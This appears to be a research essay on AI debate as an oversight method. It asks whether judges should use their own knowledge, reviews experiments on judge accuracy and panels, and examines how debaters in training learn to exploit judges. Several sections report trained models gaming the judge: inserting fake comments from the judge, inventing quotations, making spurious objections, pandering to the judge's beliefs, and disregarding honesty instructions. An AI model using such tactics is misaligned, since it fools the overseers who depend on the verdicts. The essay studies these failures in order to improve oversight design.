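A debate judge that only partly obeys a ban on using its memory still uses it in some debates. In one respect this is worse than openly allowing the judge to use its memory, because debaters who think that memory doesn't count have no reason to correct mistakes in it.

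### Grading an answer is not judging a debate

The experiments by Lee and colleagues give the best measure of how well AI judges obey such an order, but a reference differs from a debate record. The judge knows that the reference settles the matter, whereas in a debate Alice and Bob contradict each other and neither has special authority. The judge must decide who has the better case, so its own knowledge can affect the verdict without the judge openly rejecting anything, because it may just find one argument slightly more convincing.

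Debaters also give reasons, whereas nobody in the experiments argued that Mowgli's enemy was Bing Russell. Reasons might make it easier for the judge to follow the record when it contradicts what the judge remembers. When Sun and colleagues added explanations to passages that contradicted models' beliefs, the models relied on those passages more. But repeating the passage several times worked about as well, which suggests that a debater might also sway a judge just by repeating a claim.

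The penalty for using outside knowledge is also artificial in these experiments, because Lee and colleagues made sure the judge's memory conflicted with the reference. In real debates, the record and the judge's memory will often agree, and then a judge that breaks the ban will give the same verdict as one that obeys it. The failure rates therefore apply only to cases of conflict and don't show how often a ban would change a verdict.

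### What each kind of ban takes away

**Instructions** to ignore outside knowledge are easy to write and work on any subject. They stop the judge from openly relying on memory in some cases, but they can also discourage it from questioning things it should question. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) describes an answer that two people marked wrong because it didn't match the reference. The AI judge checked the original conversation, saw that the reference had the weekday wrong, and accepted the answer. A judge strictly instructed to follow the reference would have had to reject it. Sun and colleagues add that a model that follows its context blindly is easier to manipulate with instructions hidden in the text.

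**Fictional or unseen material** works better because the judge has nothing to remember. An experimenter could invent a country with its own calendar, or use a private document that no model has read. The judge keeps its language, logic and common sense, but loses the knowledge that helps people recognise an unlikely claim. It may also assume that the invented calendar works like the real one. The main limitation is that testing fictional software can't tell someone whether real software works. Carro and colleagues' method assigns the judge a belief, but doesn't remove what the judge already knows.

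**Disguised names** can be used in real cases. In *Rowe*, a court could have called Zantac "Drug A" so that the judge would not recall the manufacturer's advice. This might work well where the name triggers the memory. But the judge may still identify the drug from a description, such as a heartburn pill that people take twice a day, and a judge that doesn't recognise the drug can't notice that a debater has stated an impossible dose. Disguises also make evidence harder to check, because Bob can't quote the library maintainers' announcement without revealing which library it is about. They don't help with the leap-year rule because there is no name to disguise.

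**A less knowledgeable judge** usually reasons less well too, and it may still have more knowledge than the designer expects. Qwen-2.5-7B, about a tenth the size of Qwen-2.5-72B, lost 42.3 points on the science questions with random false references, while the larger model lost 57.6. An older model would lack recent knowledge but keep outdated beliefs, which makes it unsuitable for the library debate.

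A designer could instead withhold documents from a capable judge, but this can lead to worse answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that what a judge saw mattered more than which of three judges the researchers used, even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. In some tests, an AI system's answers ended up worse than they started after it revised them using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the material the answers had to be consistent with.

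Wistrich and colleagues recommend that one judge hear settlement demands and another decide the damages. Designers of AI debates can split the work the same way between two copies of a model, giving documents and earlier scores to one copy and having the other decide. This doesn't work for knowledge from training, because both copies have it.

### Testing the verdict instead of the explanation

**Paired tests** measure whether a ban on outside knowledge is working. The tester runs two debates that differ in only one detail, chosen so that the judge's outside knowledge supports a claim in one debate and contradicts it in the other.

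Changing only the year in the leap-year debate can test whether a judge uses outside knowledge. In one version, Alice falsely claims that 2100 is a leap year. In the other, she correctly claims that 2000 was one. Bob challenges neither claim, and the transcripts are otherwise identical, so a judge that decides only on the arguments presented has no basis for treating them differently. If the judge decides for Bob in the 2100 debate and for Alice in the 2000 debate, it has probably used its own knowledge of leap years.

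Language models sometimes change their verdicts for no apparent reason, so the tester also needs to run identical debates twice. Suppose a judge changes its verdict in 30 percent of pairs but in only 8 percent of identical reruns. The difference of 22 percentage points is a rough estimate of how often outside knowledge changes the verdict. An AI judge can decide thousands of such pairs, which would reveal effects much too small to detect with 50 human judges.

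A paired test doesn't take any ability away from the judge, but if developers select or train judges to pass it, they will favour judges that can't tell 2100 from 2000, and so remove the knowledge that would have caught Alice's mistake. The test also covers only the facts that the tester thinks to vary.

Reading the judge's explanations is easier but less reliable. An explanation that cites an outside fact, as in the *Jungle Book* example, is good evidence that the judge broke the rule, but one that cites only the record is much weaker evidence that the judge followed it, as the forecasting results show. Xu also found that a model's written analysis can conflict with its verdict. When models wrongly picked a side on claims with conflicting evidence, most models usually listed some of the opposing evidence in the same answer. Two openly available models did so less often, in 27 of 58 cases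 and 13 of 37.

In the 2100 debate, the judge might write that Alice loses because she gave no source for her claim. This is a good reason under a record-only rule, and a reader wouldn't suspect that the judge had used the calendar rule. But if the judge accepts the same unsupported claim about 2000, the missing source probably wasn't the real reason.

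## How accurate judges are with and without their own knowledge

Language models don't reliably set aside what they know, so researchers who want a judge without relevant knowledge usually pick questions it can't already answer. The early debate experiments did this, but later ones used questions that the judge had a fair chance of getting right before seeing any arguments.

### Judges who have never read the story

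Michael and colleagues ran their 2023 experiment with 19 people, twelve of them from a university debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story and the judge had not. In 91 percent of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 percent, so these judges had little knowledge of their own to rely on. They picked the right answer in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies, a barely statistically significant difference. On average, the debaters quoted 3.5 percent of the story.

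When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Human judges were right 78 percent of the time in debate and 80 percent in consultancy. This is partly because GPT-4 was less convincing when it argued for the wrong answer. As a consultant, it fooled the judge 13 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for human consultants.

Judges who couldn't read the story still had ideas about what was plausible. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates that ended in wrong verdicts and found that in 29 percent of them, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition of the judge's. A ban on outside facts wouldn't have prevented these mistakes, because the judges had no outside facts about the story.

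Khan and colleagues used stories from the same collection, with language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. They also had judges choose between the two answers with no help at all:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Without help, the AI judges did no better than chance, so any memory they had of the stories helped them little. People scored 60 percent, perhaps because some wrong answers sound implausible. Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both AI and human judges, but an AI judge that could read the full story did better still, scoring 92.5 percent.

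These are the best results for debate in this group of experiments, but the judges had hardly any background knowledge, so a ban on using it would have had little effect.

### With and without a hidden article

Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran debates both with and without a hidden source, using the same models. They used nine sets of questions and took 128 from each. In three sets, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and college-level science, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, and four models took turns as judge. This is how debate compared with letting the judge answer alone, without the article, on the text-only questions:

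| Judge | Article hidden from judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On one further set of questions, which included images, Gemini Pro 1.5 did about equally well with and without a debate.

Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so the debaters could give it little new information, and one of them always argued for the wrong answer. The two judges of intermediate strength most closely resemble a weak supervisor, and debate helped them slightly or not at all.

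On the hidden-article questions, every judge was most accurate when it could read the article itself. Even the weakest model did better this way than when it relied on passages selected and quoted by two debaters. This counts against deliberately withholding a relevant source that is short enough for the judge to read.

In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, and accuracy either fell or did not clearly change. They suspect that the weaker judges relied on their own reasoning and disregarded better reasoning from the debaters. If so, a judge can go beyond the arguments presented without recalling any outside facts, by reworking the problem and making mistakes. They also suspect that models get far more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, in which case training might remove some of debate's disadvantage.

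### People and models who start with an opinion

Carro and colleagues measured what judges believed before the debate. They chose ten topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements for each. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into them and gave up. A judge picked one statement from a pair, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again.

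About half of the 92 people who judged these debates began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The judges' overall accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Most of the gain came from the people with false beliefs, whose accuracy rose from 20 to 44.4 percent, while the others improved from 61.7 to 70.2 percent. Another 80 people heard a consultant instead of a debate. Their accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

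Debate clearly improved the human judges' accuracy, but it did not clearly make them more accurate than chance. The debate group happened to start below 50 percent, and a group that guessed unluckily the first time tends to improve just by guessing again. That doesn't explain the whole change, because 19 of the 54 people who were wrong at first switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched away from it. The group's final accuracy was 57.6 percent, with a margin of error of about 10 points for 92 people.

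AI judges began from a much stronger position, because most of the facts were probably in their training data. These are the results for models that received no assigned belief:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
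| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The losses at the bottom of the table occurred because Llama and Gemma mostly favoured whichever argument they read first. Carro and colleagues showed every debate in two versions, one with the true side's argument first and one with it second. Llama was right 83.3 percent of the time when the true side came first and 42.4 percent when it came second. For Gemma the figures were 67.7 and 27.3 percent. We can therefore learn little from these results about how background knowledge affects a verdict. Still, Gemma would have done much better by ignoring the debate and keeping its first answer.

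The larger models' results have a different complication, because the before-and-after comparison changes two things at once. The question before the debate doesn't limit what the judge may use. After the debate, the verdict prompt that Carro and colleagues print tells the judge not to rely on general knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 may have lost 6 points because the debate misled it, because it followed this instruction, or by chance. GPT-5.2 improved despite the instruction, which may have had little effect on it.

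### Debates that strengthened a false belief

AI judges rarely started out wrong, which is why Carro and colleagues also ran debates with assigned beliefs about the general topic, true in half of the runs and false in the other half. The judge's accuracy on the specific statements then changed as follows:

| Judge | Assigned a true belief | Assigned a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
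| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Debate pushed GPT-5.2 strongly towards whichever belief it had received. Its average accuracy over both kinds of belief hardly changed (51.5 to 52.5 percent) because the opposing shifts nearly cancelled out. The shifts for Claude Sonnet 4 are small enough to be chance, but the same pattern appeared in all seven sets of runs with panels of judges, most of which used that model. The smaller Qwen model shifted the most towards the belief it was given. When Carro and colleagues combined several methods of instilling a false belief, its accuracy fell from 30.7 to 4.1 percent. Debate corrected some of GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's false beliefs, though both models were still wrong most of the time.

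The rules of the debate may explain some of this. Each debater had to argue from one of the two general beliefs, so one side always built its case on the judge's assumption. In the supersonic debate, the dishonest debater argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," which is a good argument to a judge that accepts the premise.

The ban on general knowledge may also explain some of this pattern. Before the debate, GPT-5.2 chose the true statement 16.7 percent of the time despite its false belief, perhaps because it knew the facts. After the debate, the prompt barred it from using them. But the ban alone can't account for the pattern, because the consultancy prompt contains it too. In consultancy, Claude Sonnet 4 moved towards 50 percent, from 11 to 21 percent with a false belief and from 92 to 75 percent with a true one.

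Assigned beliefs aren't much like real ones, so the models' results are weak evidence that record-only judging makes false beliefs worse. A model playing someone who doubts supersonic flight can still draw on information about Concorde. Carro and colleagues point out that staying in character may also conflict with changing its verdict when the arguments are strong. GPT-5.2 may simply have kept to its assigned role more closely than the other models. The people in the experiment held false beliefs of their own, and debate corrected many of them.

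### Real disagreements about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and selected 68 with strong views. Half held mainstream beliefs, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. These people judged specific claims, such as that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, which researchers had checked against scientific papers. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over each claim for three rounds, and the judge could question them. The debaters could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side.

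| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but about half of that gap came from consultancy making them less accurate. For sceptical judges the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

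Before any debate, the sceptics were almost as accurate as the mainstream judges. Believing that vaccines don't work apparently had little effect on how well judges could tell true claims from false ones in this set, so the experiment is a weaker test of false prior beliefs than the recruitment of sceptics might suggest. Judges' confidence about the particular claim is more informative. Judges who began a debate with a wrong answer switched to the right one 61.5 percent of the time when their confidence was low and 33.3 percent of the time when it was high. An AI judge that is confident in a false claim may be similarly hard to persuade, which would limit what the debaters' replies can achieve.

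The comparison with consultancy is also flawed, because the debate judges were more practised and probably better. All 68 judges started with consultancies, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The 7-point gain within debates doesn't depend on that comparison, although careless judges might have gained less.

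Rahman and colleagues then ran the COVID-19 debates with AI judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8 percent of the time as an ordinary judge and 78.5 percent when it played one of the human participants, with that person's age, politics and opinions about the virus. The debaters also knew which persona they were addressing; when they didn't, the figure was 77.3 percent. Pretending to hold someone's opinions, some of them false, seems unlikely to make a model better at spotting the truth. Another difference between the prompts may matter more. The persona prompt instructs the judge to treat evidence as verified only if it comes with a source, and to challenge claims without one. The ordinary prompt is less strict. Some of the 9-point difference may have come from this rule, which any judge could follow.

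A further test used 184 claims about climate change, with AI judges only. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer sharply reduced accuracy, and debates reduced it less. The weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B, sometimes scored higher with debate than without help. But roughly four fifths of the claims were true, so a judge that always answered "true" would have scored about 80 percent, and small differences in accuracy on this set mean little.

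### What the comparisons can show

It is easy to read these results as a simple trend in which debate helps ignorant judges a lot and knowledgeable ones hardly at all. In percentage points that is roughly true, but a judge that is already right 85 percent of the time has only 15 points left to gain. The share of errors that debate removed, after subtracting any new ones, gives a different picture:

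| Judges | Accuracy without debate | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, human | 60% | 70% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI | 48% | 54% |
| Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 37% |
| Carro and colleagues, human | 41.3% | 28% |
| Rahman and colleagues, human | 63.2% | 19% |

By this measure, GPT-5.2 gained more than the people who judged the same debates, although it knew far more at the start. The ranking is only rough, because the questions and debaters differ between papers, and because GPT-5.2 was included in the table as the only AI judge to improve significantly among those not assigned a belief. But the ranking suggests that a judge can know a lot and still learn from a debate. The study of programs and puzzles by Elasky and colleagues suggests that this learning depends on the debaters' advantage over the judge and the judge's willingness to check, rather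 than on the judge's ignorance.

None of this settles whether to forbid a judge from using its knowledge. The judges in the experiments with hidden stories lacked the relevant facts, but a judge under a ban has them and is supposed to leave them out of its verdict. In the leap-year debate, a judge that had never heard of the calendar would have no reason to doubt Alice's claim about 2100. A judge under a ban does doubt it, and the experiments can't show how it would handle that doubt. It may look harder for a weakness in her argument that it is allowed to mention, or it may put the doubt aside and accept the claim.

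Comparing a judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when answering alone doesn't show why the two differ. If a judge scores 85 percent alone and 80 percent after a debate, the debate may have confused it, or it may have set aside good knowledge because it thought it should, and these two problems call for opposite remedies.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would give the same judge the same debates with and without an instruction to ignore its background knowledge. None of the main comparisons in these five papers does this. The prompt test by Lee and colleagues comes closest, but it measured whether a judge followed a reference answer, not whether doing so led the judge to the truth about a disputed question. Carro and colleagues could have run the direct test by deleting the sentence about general knowledge from half of their verdict prompts.

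A fuller version would use a fixed set of debates on questions with known answers. Fresh copies of the judge would read each debate and be told to decide only on the record, told to use anything they know, or given no instruction about knowledge. Each debate would appear in both orders, since order alone lowered Llama's score by 41 points. Other copies would answer every question several times without a debate, to show where the judge's own knowledge is right, where it is wrong and where the judge is only guessing.

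That last step is essential because an average can hide opposing effects, as it did for GPT-5.2. Suppose the judge's own answer is right on 85 percent of questions. On those, the ban lowers accuracy by 4 points because some falsehoods now get through. On the other 15 percent, it raises accuracy by 20 points because the judge no longer relies on its own wrong answers. The overall change is −3.4 + 3.0 = −0.4 points. A researcher who saw only that figure would report that the ban made no difference, even though it would be well worth using on subjects where the judge is often wrong.

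Some of the debates should contain a decisive falsehood that the opponent leaves unchallenged. Experimenters could create these by removing the rebuttal from a finished transcript. They could then measure how often the judge catches such a falsehood (*k* in the earlier error model) and how often it wrongly overrides a sound argument (*e*). So far, the only values for *k* and *e* are invented.

The experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. If the ban changes 4 percent of verdicts from wrong to right and 8 percent from right to wrong, a researcher needs about 600 debates, each judged under both instructions, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Carro and colleagues had about 200 verdicts per model in each condition. Collecting the extra verdicts would take little work, since the judge only has to read existing transcripts.

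The experimenters would also need paired tests, like the one with the years 2000 and 2100, to find out how far the judge obeys a ban on using its own knowledge. If the ban leaves accuracy unchanged, the judge may have obeyed it or may have kept using its knowledge. Only the second possibility would be a reason to try a stronger ban.

Fixed transcripts isolate the judge's behaviour, but they don't show how debaters would respond to a rule about what the judge may use. Researchers should therefore run a second round in which the debaters know the rule in advance and argue again.

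## What debaters learn in training from each kind of judge

Debaters in training can learn what the judge may use from which arguments win, even if nobody tells them. They learn which mistakes the judge makes in the same way. A one-off accuracy test can miss this learning completely.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story. One debater accused the true culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, for example with extra length, needless jargon or logical fallacies. The evidence in the story stayed the same. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four styles of rewriting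 ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. The researchers used only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an average rewrite might have a smaller effect.

Half of the rewrites helped the truthful side and half helped the other. Suppose people find the culprit 65 percent of the time when neither debater uses a trick. They would then be right about 74 percent of the time when the truthful debater uses one and 56 percent when the other debater does. Average accuracy would still be 65 percent, so an accuracy test would not detect the problem, but a debater in training would raise its chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points each time it used a trick.

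Small advantages like this compound over training. In a simple model, a debater starts by using the trick in 1 percent of debates, and each update multiplies the odds of using it by *e*^*a*, where *a* is the gain in reward. With *a* = 0.086, the debater uses the trick in half of its debates after 53 updates and in 99 percent after 107. Real training is messier, its speed depends on the settings, and Liu and colleagues didn't train any debaters. But none of their four styles depends on what the judge knows about the world, so a record-only judge is as exposed to them as a free-use judge.

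### Agreeing with the judge, or inventing facts

A free-use judge also rewards debaters for agreeing with its false beliefs, while a record-only judge rewards them for made-up claims that nobody rebuts. Bob's training counteracts the made-up claims, because he is rewarded for exposing them. But correcting a free-use judge's false belief, such as its memory of the removed library function, earns him no reward unless the evidence persuades the judge. Over many debates, he may learn to stop mentioning the removal.

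*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes an unbiased judge as one that starts from the true probabilities and updates them with each piece of evidence. A free-use judge with a false belief starts from the wrong probabilities, and so does a record-only judge that treats both answers as equally likely when one is far-fetched. Suppose a claim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, and Alice finds evidence that favours it by 20 to 1. An unbiased judge would conclude that the claim is about 2 percent likely. A judge that started at 50 percent would put it at about 95 percent, and Alice would learn that she can win with outlandish claims if she finds a little support for them.

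We can only infer how debaters would adapt to the other two designs. A notice-and-reply judge lets Bob earn a reward for correcting the judge's mistakes, but it also shows both debaters what it believes. An inquiring judge makes it risky to invent claims it can check, so debaters would probably switch to inventing claims it can't check.

### Mathematics debates with a weaker judge

The most direct evidence about training comes from Kenton and colleagues (2026). They trained one model to play both Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic. The judge was a smaller model that stayed the same throughout training. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems on its own. The trained model began slightly below that and soon overtook it. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run where those answers were the reward.

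| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The gain was only two points. Kenton and colleagues focus more on what happened after the peak. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. On tasks with no answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there.

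When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to write in an authoritative tone, take unexplained shortcuts, and insert fake comments from the judge or Bob. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions contained fake comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. When Bob was there to criticise her, Alice still took shortcuts but did not learn to fake comments.

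Bob could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, his criticisms grew longer until he won almost every debate, whether or not he was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they also leave him little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the designer restrains the players. Two other variations did no better than training without a critic. One allowed draws, and its result is discouraging for anyone who wants to let a judge declare a debate undecided. The other used a critic that did not learn alongside Alice.

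In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly work anything out for itself. Bob learned to make up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claim that she had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. When the researchers let Alice reply, her accuracy nearly matched what she achieved under the stronger judge without a reply, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations.

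This judge was unable to check Bob's quotations against Alice's text. A capable record-only judge could have done so, since both were in the record. But it would not have been allowed to check an invented fact about the outside world, so the bluffing is a reason to worry that debaters would invent such facts.

Asking debaters to behave better doesn't fix the problem, because training can override the instructions. Kenton and colleagues told Bob in some runs to be an honest broker who confirms correct solutions, and in others to make the strongest case against Alice. After training, Bob behaved the same way in both and rarely conceded. Training can also override a harmful instruction. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, Alice learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems.

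Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems. Solutions became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and judge hacking got worse. These outcomes are compatible because a judge that accepts 20 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of incorrect ones rejects most correct solutions, yet still rewards the solver more often for being correct. Training with a judge can therefore improve solutions even when the judge is too unreliable to settle a single question. However, the critic is learning to mislead, and in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues the same model was both critic and solver.

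### A better judge is harder to fool

A judge that can't use background knowledge is less able to recognise a false claim, so it matters how well that ability protects it from being fooled. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems. Eight frozen judges of different sizes saw each solution but not the correct answer, and no opponent challenged the solutions. Across twelve combinations of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points, but the judges accepted a growing share of answers. One judge went from accepting 57 percent of a model's answers to 91 percent. Under the weakest judge, the model's accuracy fell from 33 percent to 2 percent.

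Most of the wrong answers the judge accepted were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The judge could have caught this just by checking the addition.

Wang scored how deeply each judge was fooled on a scale from 0, where it accepts no more wrong answers than at the start, to 1, where it accepts them all. For the smaller of the two trained models, three judges from the Qwen family scored 0.98, 0.82 and 0.37 in order of increasing size. Across families, large judges could still be fooled, and the largest from three developers scored 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. A judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was a better predictor than its size, with a correlation of −0.69 between that ability and the score.

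A judge's lead over the model it supervises seemed to matter less than the judge's own ability. A judge six times the size of the model it supervised in training was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a larger judge that was five times the size of its model. Twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations properly. If the judge's own ability matters more, forbidding it to use what it knows should make judge hacking faster on factual questions, but nobody has tested this.

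### Eleven rejected answers

A judge that uses its beliefs might pass on its knowledge as well as its errors. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) examined what a model learns from its judge and applies to new questions. In 814 training runs, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

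Among the 750 training questions, a Llama model correctly named the capitals of twelve former states, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. It gave "Rome" a 96 percent chance of being right for the Roman Republic, for example, but the researchers had set it to accept only answers it scored above 98 percent, to discourage guessing. After training, the Llama model refused to name 98 percent of the former-state capitals it had known, including those of Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, which were not in the training questions. It still answered questions about present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94 percent of the places it had refused.

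To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance set the verdicts on the twelve answers by hand and changed nothing else. With a grader about as lenient as an answer key, the model refused 5 percent of the unseen capitals when they accepted all twelve answers and 90 percent when they rejected all twelve. It even refused most of the former-state capitals that the judge would have accepted.

Errors about single answers hardly carried over to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. Correct knowledge didn't carry over much either. Even a grader with the answer key improved only about one answer in a hundred on new questions, because a reward can only reinforce answers the model already gives.

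These models had no opponents, and a debater who could quote an encyclopedia might have persuaded the judge to accept Rome as the answer. If the pattern holds in debate, a free-use judge that misremembers one library function does limited damage. But a judge that doubts every report of a removed function because its training data is old could teach debaters never to mention removals, even for libraries that did not come up in training.

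The same result suggests a limit on training under a record-only judge. Bob might learn from rewards to demand a source for every date, but he won't learn the rule for century years if he never produces it himself. If debaters begin training with the same gap in their knowledge, they may still have it afterward.

### Hiding the judge's beliefs

A designer might keep the judge's beliefs secret, because debaters can't easily pander to beliefs they don't know. Some evidence suggests that models pander even before being trained on verdicts. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four language models about moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, and kept 145 questions on which every model gave a stable answer. They then described to each model a judge whose character suggested the opposite view to the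 model's own, and asked which side the model wanted to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side.

The description of the judge was fictional. The actual judge was a weaker model instructed to be objective, and it found debaters more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Pandering therefore makes debaters less persuasive, at least to a judge that doesn't hold the belief they are pandering to. If the judge did hold that belief, training would show debaters whether appealing to it persuades the judge more than arguing for what they themselves believe.

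Secrecy matters less when debaters can't choose their side. In the COVID-19 debates by Rahman and colleagues, telling debaters with assigned sides about the judge's persona changed the judge's accuracy by only about one point. Also, if a notice-and-reply judge speaks after the last statements, it reveals its belief too late for Alice to change her answer in that debate, although she can use the information in the next one.

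Over a training run, debaters can learn a judge's doubts from its verdicts, even if the judge never states them. The models in Yue and Vance's experiment learned from verdicts alone that the judge doubted answers about former states. When the grader was strict, four rejected answers were enough to make Llama refuse questions on 85 percent of the unseen capitals. A designer of a notice-and-reply judge might keep notices out of training. That could still hide a belief about a single fact, but it probably wouldn't hide a doubt about a whole kind of claim.

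### Panels of judges

Another remedy is to have several judges vote, so that a debater has to exploit the errors of most of them at once. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, proposes juries of human judges because debaters can steer an argument towards one judge's blind spots. He warns that juries help only if their members' errors are relatively uncorrelated, and that they can amplify a bias that all members share. For example, if each juror is right only 40 percent of the time on a type of question, the majority vote of five jurors will be right 32 percent of the time, even if they vote independently.

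Human judges seem to benefit from voting. Carro and colleagues (2026) grouped the human judges from their debates and counted each group's votes. The majority was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent. No voting rule significantly improved the AI panels, and neither did raising the number of judges from three to seven.

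The trouble with AI panels is that their members make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much a panel's errors vary, which implies that *K* judges are worth

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With *ρ* = 0.2, five judges are worth 2.8. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within panels built from Qwen3 models, and at 0.95 five judges are worth 1.04. Mixing models from different families did not make the errors independent either. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three was right 89.61 percent of the time and the best single judge 89.55 percent.

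These figures come from grading, where nobody is trying to fool the panel. In Yue and Vance's training experiment, five judges voting together rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct capitals, and the trained models refused 85 and 95 percent of the questions in that category. Wang's results are slightly more encouraging. Wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly ever fooled a judge from the Llama family, but those that had fooled the larger Qwen judges sometimes did. A mixed panel may therefore catch tricks that work on one weak judge but still miss those that exploit errors good judges share.

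Letting AI judges discuss a case can make them less accurate. In panels of identical models, Carro and colleagues found that a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one (25.8 against 17.7 percent in panels of three). Forcing those panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. In panels of different models the tendency reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven judges from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Those judges also had different personas, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or of personas helped. Designers would do better to have panel members vote separately, unless the members are really different.

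### Changing the judge during training

Debaters have unlimited time to find the weaknesses of a frozen judge. In the simple model of training, a debater with an 8.6-point trick uses it in only about 5 percent of debates after 20 updates. If the developer fixes the weakness then and the trick starts to lose, the debater stops using it before it becomes a habit.

Giving the judge current documentation may be enough to correct a false belief about the world. But someone has to notice the belief first, and average accuracy won't reveal it, because the eleven wrong verdicts about capitals were only 1.5 percent of that training set. Yue and Vance recommend having the judge assess a sample of answers that are very likely right before training, and counting its rejections separately for each kind of question. After training, developers should count the model's refusals the same way.

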